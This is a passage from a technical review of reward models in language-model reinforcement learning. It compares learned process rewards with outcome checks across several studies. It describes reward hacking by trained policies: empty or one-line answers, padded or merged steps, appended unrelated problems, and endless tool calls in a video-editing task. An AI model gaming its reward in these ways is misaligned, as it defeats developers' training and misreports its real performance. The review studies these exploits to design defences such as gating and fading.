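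The last two columns show the most favorable results here for a learned reward with no outcome signal. On both Math policies, the learned reward beat the outcome reward in completed runs. The size of the gain is weaker evidence about the reward model than it seems, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B has improved even under random rewards.

### What the hacked answers looked like

Policies that exploited the supervised reward model wrote empty answers or little more than a line break, and earned a reward of about 0.65. In one run, the policy later switched to adding instructions to the prompt, for instance about when to put the final answer in a box.

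Qwen2.5-7B exploited the unsupervised reward model in a milder way, by writing one correct step and stopping. When asked for the sum of the values of $n$ with $|2n - 7| = 3$, it explained that $2n - 7$ must be 3 or −3 but did not solve for $n$ or give the sum. This answer received a reward of 0.99.

The way the training combined step scores helps to explain both exploits. Gadetsky and colleagues used a method from *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) that sets an answer's reward to roughly its lowest step score. The usual alternative is to add the scores. Ten steps at 0.9 then total 9 and five steps at 0.95 total 4.75, so a policy can gain by writing more steps that score well. When Cheng and colleagues tested the sum, training collapsed almost at once because policies learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem. Using the minimum removes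 that incentive but creates a smaller one to write fewer steps, since one safe step at 0.99 gets a higher reward than ten steps that include a 0.9.

To find out why the two reward models led to different exploits, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model with the supervised procedure, but on labels that the unsupervised procedure had produced. With this reward model, Qwen2.5-7B stopped giving empty answers and instead put its whole solution into one long step, which still games the reward but does answer the question. The type of exploit therefore seems to come mainly from the labels, although the evidence comes from only one policy.

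### Why checking 10% of the problems was not enough

Cheng and colleagues had proposed countering hacking by adding an outcome reward on only 10% of the training problems. In their own runs, which used the same three policies and a different process reward model, hacking decreased, and the mixture of rewards produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five tests.

Gadetsky and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the benefit of adding an outcome reward. All three policies still ended up hacking the supervised reward model, and in one run Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so sooner with the outcome reward than without it. Qwen2.5-7B still exploited the unsupervised reward model. The two Math policies, which had not exploited that model even without the outcome reward, finished within 0.3 points of their earlier averages.

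Part of the reason is that correctness added at most 0.1 to the average reward. The team added the two rewards with equal weight, so a correct answer gained 1 point on a checked problem and nothing extra on the other 90%. An exploit whose learned score is more than 0.1 above a correct answer's therefore still earns more reward on average.

A policy can also collapse before it has seen many problems with an outcome reward. Each batch had 64 problems, of which about six carried that reward, so a policy that collapses at iteration 30 has seen only about 190 of them. Once its answers are all empty, every answer in a group gets the same outcome reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from it. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that a larger share of problems with the outcome reward, or a different weighting, might help, but they did not try either.

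### Success and process reward in a text game

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) tracked learned reward and real success together in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy and the reward model both started from Llama3.2-3B. The policy first played thousands of games, and the reward model learned from them to predict how often games that included a given action ended in success. The policy then trained on those predictions alone. In this method, called AgentPRM, game outcomes shape the reward model beforehand but don't correct it while the policy trains.

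With a reward model trained on 10,000 games, the success rate rose to 82%, began to fall after about 400 training steps, and ended at 70%, while the learned reward on validation tasks kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same over-optimisation curve using a gold model instead of actual task success. Each evaluation set has fewer than 140 games, so the fall amounts to about 16 games, which is somewhat more than chance would usually produce.

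Choudhury suspected that 10,000 games were too few and also trained a reward model on 70,000. The paper plots the success rate for this second model but not the learned reward, so it is unclear whether the extra data prevented the divergence or only postponed it. Another experiment supports the suspicion. In a second run with 10,000 games, the success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury then added a reward term based on 70,000 games played by an older policy, and the success rate rose steadily to 82%.

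Retraining also helped. Over three rounds, each with a reward model trained on the latest policy's games, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Without measuring success, however, it was hard to tell when a round had gone on too long. Choudhury tried an ensemble of reward models trained on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all their scores kept rising.

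In the same paper, Choudhury trained another reward model to separate an expert's moves from the policy's, with no outcome information. Two rounds of training raised success from 64.9% to 86.6%, whereas Fanconi and colleagues got poor results from the same kind of comparison in the R-AIRL ablation. One possible reason for the difference is that the expert in ALFWorld was also a Llama model trained for the same game, so the reward model had less difference in style to pick up. Games also leave less room for style, because a move either changes the game's state or doesn't.

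### Starting skill

The simplest explanation for the differences between policies is that stronger models are less prone to reward hacking. A policy that already solves most problems gives the critic many correct answers to learn from, and exploits can increase its reward less over its ordinary answers. Qwen3-4B fits this explanation, since it had the best GSM8K results with imitation and with the outcome reward, and the dense reward barely hurt its results.

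The other models don't fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B did better than Llama3.1-8B with imitation and with the outcome reward on GSM8K, but much worse with the dense reward. In the runs by Gadetsky and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate than the 1.5B version and exploited the supervised reward model sooner.

The policy's skill has a clearer effect when the reward comes from its own answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to every answer that matches the most common one in its group and 0 to the rest. They prove that if the most common answer stays the same during training, the policy converges on it. In the fraction problem, a policy that starts by giving the correct answer, 14, in 50% of samples and 7 in 30% would end up always answering 14. If those percentages were swapped, it would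 end up always giving the wrong answer, 7.

In longer runs with majority voting as the reward, accuracy typically rose at first and then collapsed. Across seven models, the time before the collapse correlated strongly with how much each model gained from training on known answers. But majority voting has no separate reward model with its own blind spots, so these results are only indirect evidence about R-AIRL.

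### Prior tuning

Earlier tuning also affected how long the majority-vote runs remained stable. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while the Tulu 3 version, which has the same architecture and pretraining, lasted longer. The official instruction-tuned version lasted longest of the Llama models, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model saturated by about step 180, as did the plain base model. The Qwen2.5 versions specialised in mathematics or reasoning stayed stable.

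He and colleagues describe the difference between the model families as architectural. But their first comparison was between 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and in their tests smaller models lasted longer than larger ones from the same family. Size, pretraining data and tuning could also explain the difference.

Qwen3-4B's stability in the R-AIRL comparison could come from reinforcement learning it had before the experiment began, but no run in the comparison tests this. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a reward hacking experiment that used models from late 2024, before training on checked outcomes became a standard part of tuning, because such training could change or mask the hacking. Qwen3-4B is newer than those models, and the two models that did worse in the R-AIRL comparison are older.

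### How often the policy samples the exploit

The third explanation has the most theoretical support. A policy can't learn from an exploit it never writes, and in the two-model example from the theory section, the same reward model helped model A but harmed model B because B wrote exploits more often.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a run in which a language-model judge supplied the only reward and the researchers had not seeded the policy with exploits. The policy produced 5 exploit answers in 76,800 samples, and no exploit became established.

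The starting rate of hacking doesn't determine when hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) reports that some policies with a higher initial rate took much longer to be dominated by hacking, and finds that the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times under different training recipes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result with a flawed checker in place of a learned reward. On a separate coding test, Qwen3-8B's rate of hacking rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% after it.

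These findings are compatible with the theory if the exploit's lead in reward differs too. In a rough model, each update raises the log-odds of an exploit in proportion to that lead. An exploit that starts at 10% of answers has log-odds of −2.2, and one that starts at 0.1% has −6.9. If both gain 0.05 per update, the first reaches half of all answers after 44 updates and the second after 138. If the rarer exploit has four times the lead, it reaches half after 35 updates.

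The samples a policy collects also limit how much a reward model can improve it. In ALFWorld, Choudhury kept the starting policy and the reward model fixed and changed only the situations the policy practised from, taking half of them from an expert's games. The success rate was 82%, compared with 73.9% without this change. A prompt that asked the policy to explore different strategies raised it to 84%.

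Nobody has published the numbers needed to decide between these explanations for the largest contrast, between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Researchers would need to freeze one critic, count how often each policy writes answers that the critic overrates before training, and repeat the training with several seeds. Gadetsky and colleagues came closest, with fixed reward models and three seeds, but all their policies were Qwen2.5 models, and they did not report how often each one wrote empty or one-step answers before training.

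## Experiments that combine a learned reward with an outcome check

A developer with both a reward model and an outcome check can combine them in several ways. The simplest is to add the two rewards. Another is to use the learned score only to rank answers with the same outcome, so that it can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. The developer can also start training with both rewards and gradually remove the learned one. In the two-model example from the theory section, the exploit still had the highest reward after a small bonus for correct answers was added, while a gate removed its advantage. Experiments on real models mostly show the same pattern, although gating has a drawback and some forms of addition are fairly safe.

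### Adding the rewards

Early attempts to add a learned reward to an outcome reward went badly. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. (Jiaxuan Gao led this team, while Leo Gao led the scaling-law experiments.) Every run had a success reward for reaching the correct final answer, and most runs added a learned reward to it. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

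| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Success reward | 30.6% |
| Success + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Success + process reward model | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Success + process reward model, scores normalised | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Success + process reward model, with Clipping | 30.3% |
| Success + process reward model, with Delta | 30.7% |
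| Success + process reward model, with both | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it predicts whether the final answer is right and the success reward already measures that. The process reward model cut the policy's accuracy by more than half in a single epoch.

As in the runs where Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, extra steps raised the total. In one example, the policy began with ordinary steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then added steps of a single word or symbol, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20, until the total reached 146. A correct answer was worth 5 on this scale, so six more ordinary steps at 0.93 or 34 one-word or one-symbol steps at 0.15 were worth more than solving the problem.

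The labelling method may explain why needless steps scored well. A language model tried to finish the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Restating a known fact doesn't prevent the model from reaching the answer, so a restatement usually counts as correct.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, both of which stop a solution from earning more simply by having more steps. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and sets any positive result to zero:

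$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, steps that score 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.20 receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −0.70. Adding another good step would leave the total unchanged, while adding another empty step that scores 0.20 would lower it by 0.70.

Delta gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

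The same four steps now earn 0.03, 0.02, 0.93 and 0. These add up to 0.98 because every score except the first cancels, and adding more steps would not change the sum. The sum from any later step onward equals that step's own score. A step can therefore gain from its own quality and from a correct final answer, but not from the number of steps that follow it.

A process score is at most 1, so under Delta no wrong solution can earn as much as a correct one, which gets at least 5. Clipping alone doesn't guarantee this, because a correct solution with eight steps scored 0.2 each would lose 5.6 at the threshold above and end up below a short wrong solution that lost nothing. In principle this leaves an incentive to write fewer steps, although training with Clipping stayed stable. The team also tested two older remedies, a length penalty and dividing the reward by the number of steps, on artificially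 padded solutions. Both still gave some padded solutions a higher reward than the originals.

With both repairs in place, the process reward no longer did harm, but it added little. Across six Qwen models, adding it to the success reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the policy always chose its most likely next token. Individual differences of that size could easily be due to chance. When the policy sampled its answers instead, all six models improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which is better evidence of a small benefit.

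### How step rewards invite different exploits

Policies can exploit step scores in ways other than padding. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) described three exploits by a Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy. The paper's reward models write out a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. These runs had no outcome check, so they are evidence about the learned part of a combined reward.

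When the reward was just the final verdict, the policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave a full score. With the two process reward models, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to almost zero. With a model trained only to give the final verdict, the collapse came later, at about step 400. The team prevented this by giving no reward unless the solution had exactly one answer section, one boxed result and no text after the answer.

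The second exploit was to inflate the number of steps. It appeared when the team mixed the final verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0, with the share of steps that the reward model marked correct:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct. If one of five steps is wrong, the share of correct steps, $k/n$, is 0.8. Splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises the share to 0.95 and the reward by 0.06, although the error remains. On one problem, the policy's solution grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later.

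Another formula had the opposite effect and led the policy to put whole solutions into one step. It gave each correct step in an $n$-step solution a reward of $1/n$, so a correct step earned 0.2 in a five-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution.

An outcome check would catch the appended problems, because neither the failed attempt nor the appended answer would match the reference. It would not prevent splitting or merging the steps of a correct solution, since the final answer stays the same. If the two rewards are summed, the policy can receive both the outcome reward and the step bonus.

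Once the format rules were in place, the final verdict worked well without an outcome check. Rahman and colleagues report an average of 47.4% on six mathematics tests with their best reward model, compared with 43.9% for an outcome reward and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Even with the same reward model, results evidently depend heavily on how the step scores enter the reward.

### Ranking answers within each outcome

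HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the method that Tao and colleagues propose in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, uses the verifier to set the range of the reward and the learned score to set the position within that range. For each problem, it separates the answers that the verifier accepts from those it rejects, and rescales the learned scores within each set:

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,u & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,u & \text{if it accepts the answer} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{r - \min r}{\max r - \min r + \epsilon}$$

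The minimum and maximum cover only answers in the same set, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, which the team used for problems with easily checked answers, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05.

The next table applies the formula to the four answers to the fraction problem from the first section, where the reward model scored a fluent wrong answer higher than the right one.

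| Answer | Learned score | Advantage, learned score alone | HERO reward | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 | +0.75 | 0.95 | +1.72 |
| Fluent but wrong | 2.6 | +1.21 | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | −0.84 | −0.04 | −0.64 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.12 | −0.05 | −0.66 |

The right answer gets 0.95 because it is the only accepted answer, which makes its own score the minimum of its set. The update now makes the fluent answer less likely, though its probability falls less than that of the other wrong answers.

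HERO also gives more weight to problems where the learned scores vary more. In the paper's formula, this weight multiplies every reward for a problem by the same number. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which would cancel that number, so HERO presumably applies the weight after that step or skips the division.

The experiments used two policies, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, a Llama descendant further trained on mathematics. Both were first briefly fine-tuned on their own correct solutions. The learned reward came from AceMath-7B-RM. Each policy trained on either 2,000 problems with easily checked answers or 2,000 with hard-to-check answers. In each cell below, the first number is the average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers. The second is the average on two tests with hard-to-check answers, where a GPT-4-series model compared each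 answer with the reference.

| Policy and training problems | Before training | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy to check | 48.2 / 47.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard to check | 48.2 / 47.1 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| OctoThinker, easy to check | 33.3 / 27.0 | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker, hard to check | 33.3 / 27.0 | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |

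HERO had the highest average in every comparison. It also led on an even mixture of the two kinds of problem, scoring 58.8% with Qwen and 40.2% with OctoThinker on the easily checked tests.

Neither single reward was consistently better than the other. After training on easily checked problems, the verifier beat the reward model by 1.9 points for Qwen but trailed it by 0.5 for OctoThinker, on the easily checked tests. That second gap is small enough to be noise. The training problems made a larger difference. With hard-to-check problems, the verifier left Qwen slightly below its starting accuracy on the easily checked tests, at 47.4%, while the reward model alone raised it to 55.1%. (The paper's text calls the 47.4 a result on hard-to-check tests, but its tables list it under the easy ones.)

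The reward model alone beat the starting checkpoint in all eight comparisons, but Tao and colleagues also show training curves in which it failed completely. On hard-to-check problems, the average learned score rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. In the results table, Qwen scores 79.6% on the same test after training on such problems, so the 79.6% must come from an earlier checkpoint or another run.

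On easily checked problems, the same reward model caused no collapse, and accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there. The AceMath reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, so hard-to-check problems are less like its training data, and its errors on them may be easier to exploit. But the researchers sorted problems by whether the verifier accepted a sampled solution. The hard-to-check set therefore probably includes ordinary problems that the sampling model got wrong, and their difficulty may have contributed to the collapse.

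### What the ranking adds

Tao and colleagues also tried a plain weighted sum of the learned reward and the verifier's reward when training Qwen on easily checked problems. With the verifier's share of the total weight at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, accuracy on the easily checked tests was 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9%, compared with 58.3% for the verifier alone. Tao and colleagues describe addition as destabilising, but these figures seem to show a lack of benefit rather than a collapse. The share is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the learned score. If the raw learned score rises to 30, then even with a weight of 0.1 it contributes 3 points, more than the verifier can.

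The poor result may have come partly from adding a learned score that mostly repeats the verifier's verdict, but less accurately. On problems with both accepted and rejected answers, the reward model scored a random accepted answer above a random rejected one 79% of the time on average. HERO instead uses the score to distinguish between answers that the verifier treats as equal.

Most of HERO's gain came from ranking the answers its verifier rejected. A version that applied the learned score only to these answers and gave every accepted answer the same reward reached 61.4% accuracy on the easily checked tests, compared with 62.0% for the full method. Ranking rejected answers lets the policy learn even when all its answers are wrong, and it can reduce the harm when the verifier rejects a correct answer because of its format.

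A better verifier provides some of the same benefit. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether answers were correct, in place of the rule-based check, accuracy on the hard-to-check tests was 62.5%, compared with 57.1% for the rule-based verifier and 66.3% for HERO. The change made no difference on the easily checked tests. A larger reward model didn't help much. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter AceMath model with the 72-billion-parameter version raised the easily checked average from 62.0% to 62.8% and lowered the score on one hard-to-check test from 73.2% to 71.4%.

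### Using the learned score only for correct answers

A stricter rule ignores the learned score of every wrong answer, which is what HERO does if $\alpha$ is 0. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, used such a gate to make solutions shorter. Their reward model gives each solution a conciseness score $c$ between 0.1 and 1, and the total reward is

$$R = o\,\big[1 + \alpha\, c\,(s + d)\big]$$

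where $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of conciseness. The factor $s$ falls from 1 to about 0.37 during training. The factor $d$ rises from 1 to 2.72 with the share of correct answers to the problem, so conciseness counts for more on easy problems.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, training is almost over, and half the answers in the group are right. Then $s + d$ is about 2.02. A wordy correct solution with $c = 0.3$ earns 1.61, a concise correct one with $c = 0.8$ earns 2.61, and every wrong answer earns 0. If the developer simply added the conciseness term to the outcome reward, a one-line wrong answer with $c = 1$ would earn 2.02, more than the wordy correct solution.

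The team ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the gate with a weighted sum lowered the outcome reward on validation problems by 9.8%. Removing the gradual decline in $s$ lowered it by 3.9%, and removing $d$ lowered it by 4.9%. The gate was thus the most important of the three parts. The comparison is reasonably reliable because it used about 1,600 validation problems.

The overall gain in accuracy is less certain. Across five tests, average accuracy rose from 39.3% with the outcome reward alone to 42.5% with the gated reward, and solutions became 20% shorter. But accuracy fell slightly on MATH-500 and on a set of olympiad problems. The average rose because of gains on a science test and on a mathematics competition with only 40 problems, of which the policy solved five more. With Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, solutions became 39% and 18% shorter, and average accuracy rose slightly.

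The same paper reports an extreme example of what can happen when another term is added to the outcome reward. The term, taken from earlier work, is based on answer length and involves no reward model. Llama3.1-8B trained this way averaged only 9 tokens per answer and reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 15.9% for the outcome reward alone. It had evidently stopped reasoning and was just stating answers. A gate makes such guessing less rewarding but can't rule it out, because a bare guess that happens to be right still passes the check and is as concise as possible.

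Guessing is a bigger problem when there are only two possible answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy is a reward model that critiques two answers and then picks the better one. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly. The team therefore added a process reward for critiques that resemble a person's critique of the same answers. Where no human critique was available, another trained model predicted the resemblance. A wrong choice earned a reward of 0 regardless of the critique, a rule the team called outcome regularisation.

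Averaged over seven benchmarks, accuracy was 61.6% with the outcome reward alone, 62.8% with an ungated process reward and 63.4% with a gated one. (The paper prints 64.8% for the gated version, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The gated version was better on five of the seven benchmarks. Without the gate, critique quality also stagnated or declined late in training.

This effect is much smaller than in the conciseness experiment, and the ungated reward still beat the outcome reward alone. This is probably because a wrong choice almost always came with a bad critique, so the ungated reward rarely gave a wrong choice a high score. A wrong answer can easily be concise, however. A gate therefore helps most when wrong answers can get high learned scores.

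### Fading the learned reward out

A learned reward may be useful early in training and harmful later. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested this on film trailer editing. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, could inspect clips, call editing tools and write files over multiple turns. The four types of task were selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them into a rough cut, and adding sound and transitions for a fine cut. The team trained the policy on 716 tasks for 50 updates and tested it on 81 tasks from other films.

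The outcome reward scored the finished edit. For the process reward, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each turn 1 for progress, 0 for routine work or −1 for an error, and the team averaged three such judgments. They computed a separate advantage from each reward and added the two:

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, A_{\text{process}}$$

If a run has an outcome advantage of −0.6 and one of its turns has a process advantage of +1.5, that turn's total advantage at $\lambda = 0.5$ is $-0.6 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = +0.15$. Training therefore makes the turn more likely, even though the run did worse than average.

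One version kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout, while the other kept it there for 20 updates and then lowered it along a cubic curve, to 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and 0 from update 30 onwards. In the table, scores run from 0 to 1, and "all tasks" includes the ordering tasks. A run counts as cut off if the policy reached its limit on turns or text before finishing.

| Training reward | Selecting shots | Rough cut | Fine cut | All tasks | Runs cut off |
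|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + process, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + process, fading weight | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the policy learned to keep gathering evidence instead of delivering an edit. It made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone, and used 82 of its 100 turns on average. The judge could score each inspection as progress even when the policy never finished. After about update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

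Fading the weight prevented most of this damage and gave the highest overall score. However, 6.2% of runs were still unfinished, which suggests that the habit had not disappeared completely. Once the weight is zero, the learned reward no longer encourages the exploit, but the outcome reward still has to train away whatever the policy has already learned.

The benefit is clearest on the fine cut, where the policy averaged more than 60 turns even under the outcome reward alone. An outcome reward gives all these turns the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues found that the untrained model mixed good and bad turns more in its fine-cut runs than in its runs on other tasks, so judging the turns separately could plausibly help.

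That result needs some caution because the outcome score for the fine cut came entirely from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes it a learned reward too. The selecting and ordering tasks had a fully rule-based score. Fading scored 0.804 on selecting and 0.552 on ordering, compared with 0.821 and 0.500 for the outcome reward alone. With only 14 and 15 test tasks, these differences don't establish a benefit in either direction.

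The team trained one model with one random seed, and they chose when to fade the weight after watching the fixed-weight run fail. A developer starting a new task wouldn't have that information. If the weight fades too late, the model may also have stopped giving any correct answers for the outcome reward to reinforce. The policies trained by Gadetsky and colleagues, for example, gave only empty answers, and every outcome reward was 0.

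### Which combinations block an exploit

The table compares the formulas on the fraction problem by giving the GRPO advantage of the fluent wrong answer in two cases. In the first, one of the other answers is right. In the second, all four answers are wrong, but the learned scores are the same as in the first.

| Reward | One answer right | All answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score alone | +1.21 | +1.21 |
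| Learned score, plus 1 if correct | +0.80 | +1.21 |
| Learned score, plus 5 if correct | +0.02 | +1.21 |
| HERO, α = β = 0.05 | −0.43 | +1.21 |
| Learned score if correct, otherwise 0 | −0.58 | 0 |

Simply adding a correctness bonus to the learned score reduces the advantage of an exploit but may not eliminate it, as in the mixture that failed for Gadetsky and colleagues. A wrong answer can't outscore a correct one if the bonus is larger than any possible lead in learned score, as it is in Delta.

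HERO always scores right answers above wrong ones, but training can still reinforce the exploit. If all the answers are wrong, HERO ranks them by learned score. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as with the learned score alone, however small $\alpha$ is. Without the division, the fluent answer's advantage would be only +0.05, compared with +0.72 for the right answer in the first situation. An exploit can get a small positive advantage even when one answer is right. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ and eight answers (one right, one exploit and six with the lowest score), the exploit's advantage is +0.15.

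How much this matters depends on how often the policy is right. With eight answers per problem, a policy that is right 50% of the time gets all eight wrong 0.4% of the time. This rises to 17% for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 66% for one that is right 5% of the time. Under HERO, a weak policy can therefore get much of its training signal from the learned score alone. The gate avoids this risk by giving no signal when every answer is wrong, but it also removes the ranking of rejected answers, which produced most of HERO's gain.

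A gate with positive scores therefore blocks any exploit that fails the outcome check from the first update, whereas fading blocks it only once the learned reward's weight reaches zero. Neither helps against an exploit that passes the check, such as the theory section's example of a correct guess with an invented justification.

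## Reward models trained or updated on outcomes

HERO and similar methods use the outcome in the reward formula and leave the reward model unchanged. Outcomes can also be used to train the reward model, as they were for R-AIRL's critic. The methods below use outcomes to produce better step scores, and some keep updating the reward model while the policy trains.

### Why a fixed reward model goes out of date

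A reward model learns from one set of answers, but training the policy against that model leads the policy to write different ones. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Under the bound from the theory section, a reward model's low error on the checked answers likewise guarantees little if those answers don't cover what the trained policy will write.

Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1% of a policy's answers at the start of training. A batch of 1,000 graded answers then contains one exploit on average, and 37% of such batches contain none, so the reward model has almost no examples of the exploit to learn from. Once training has raised the share to 10%, a new batch contains about 100 exploits. Grading fresh answers therefore exposes an exploit only after it has started to become more common.

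Fresh labels are hard to get for process reward models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls collecting step labels at scale prohibitively expensive. Final answers in mathematics and coding are easy to check, so researchers have looked for ways to get step scores from outcome labels.

### PRIME's token rewards

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which trains a policy and a process reward model together. The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and each token's reward depends on how its probability differs from that in a reference model:

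$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\beta$ only sets the scale of the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a token's reward is +0.07 if $\pi_\phi$ assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and −0.07 if $\pi_\phi$ assigns it half. In the main runs, both models start as copies of the policy, so every token's reward is 0 at first.

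The token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer, $r_\phi(y)$, which training treats as the log-odds that the answer is correct. With $o = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$-\,o \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y)\big) - (1-o) \log\big(1 - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

This method does not label individual tokens. Only the total of their rewards has to match the answer's label, whereas R-AIRL's dense critic applied that label to each token separately. An opening line equally common in right and wrong solutions can therefore keep a reward near 0.

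The running total also has a meaning partway through an answer:

$$\sum_{i \le t} r_\phi(y_i) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\,e^{\,r_\phi(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{\le t}\big]$$

This follows because $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Averaging this ratio over the endings that the reference model might write cancels the reference model's probabilities for those endings. The probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ gives the endings add up to 1, so only the ratio for the tokens so far remains. The running total is therefore a kind of average of the scores still reachable, weighted towards the high ones, and a token's reward is the change it makes to that average. The identity holds even when $r_\phi$ is wrong, so if $r_\phi$ is too high for an answer, the tokens leading to it get undeserved credit.

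*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this way of scoring steps. It reports that adding step labels from Math-Shepherd, a dataset of automatically labelled solutions, did not improve results further.

In each round of PRIME, the policy writes several answers to each problem (four in the main run), and a verifier grades them. A filter drops some problems according to the policy's accuracy on them. The reward model scores every token and then takes a training step on the same graded answers. Finally, the policy takes its own step. In the simplest version, the advantage of token $t$ is

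$$A_t = o + \sum_{s \ge t} r_\phi(y_s)$$

PRIME's main runs use RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The outcome reward stays in the formula throughout, so PRIME can't show whether an updated reward model could replace it.

### Updated and frozen reward models

To test the updates, Cui and colleagues trained a policy based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different reward models. They used EurusPRM, which had already learned from about 500,000 graded answers by Llama and Qwen models, both frozen and with updates. Another reward model started as a copy of the policy, with no earlier reward training, and learned only from the policy's graded answers.

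They then measured how often each reward model could tell the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones. The frozen EurusPRM was accurate at first but got worse over roughly 200 steps, while the updated reward models became more accurate. The updated EurusPRM also produced a better policy than the frozen one, and the reward model that started as a copy of the policy did much better than EurusPRM. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the policy and the reward model from the same weights reduces the distribution shift.

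EurusPRM was also trained on outcome labels, so this comparison isolates the value of recent labels. Its accuracy probably didn't fall only because the remaining mistakes became harder to spot as the policy improved, since the same difficulty presumably applied to the updated reward models, and their accuracy rose.

PRIME also did better than the outcome reward alone. After 240 steps, the average score on seven mathematics and coding tests under RLOO was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without it. Under GRPO, it was 37.8% with PRIME and 36.1% without. Each step took 28% longer, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. It still did better in a run of 800 steps. When training started from the base model, without the initial fine-tuning, progress stopped after about 50 steps, possibly because the answers had become less varied.

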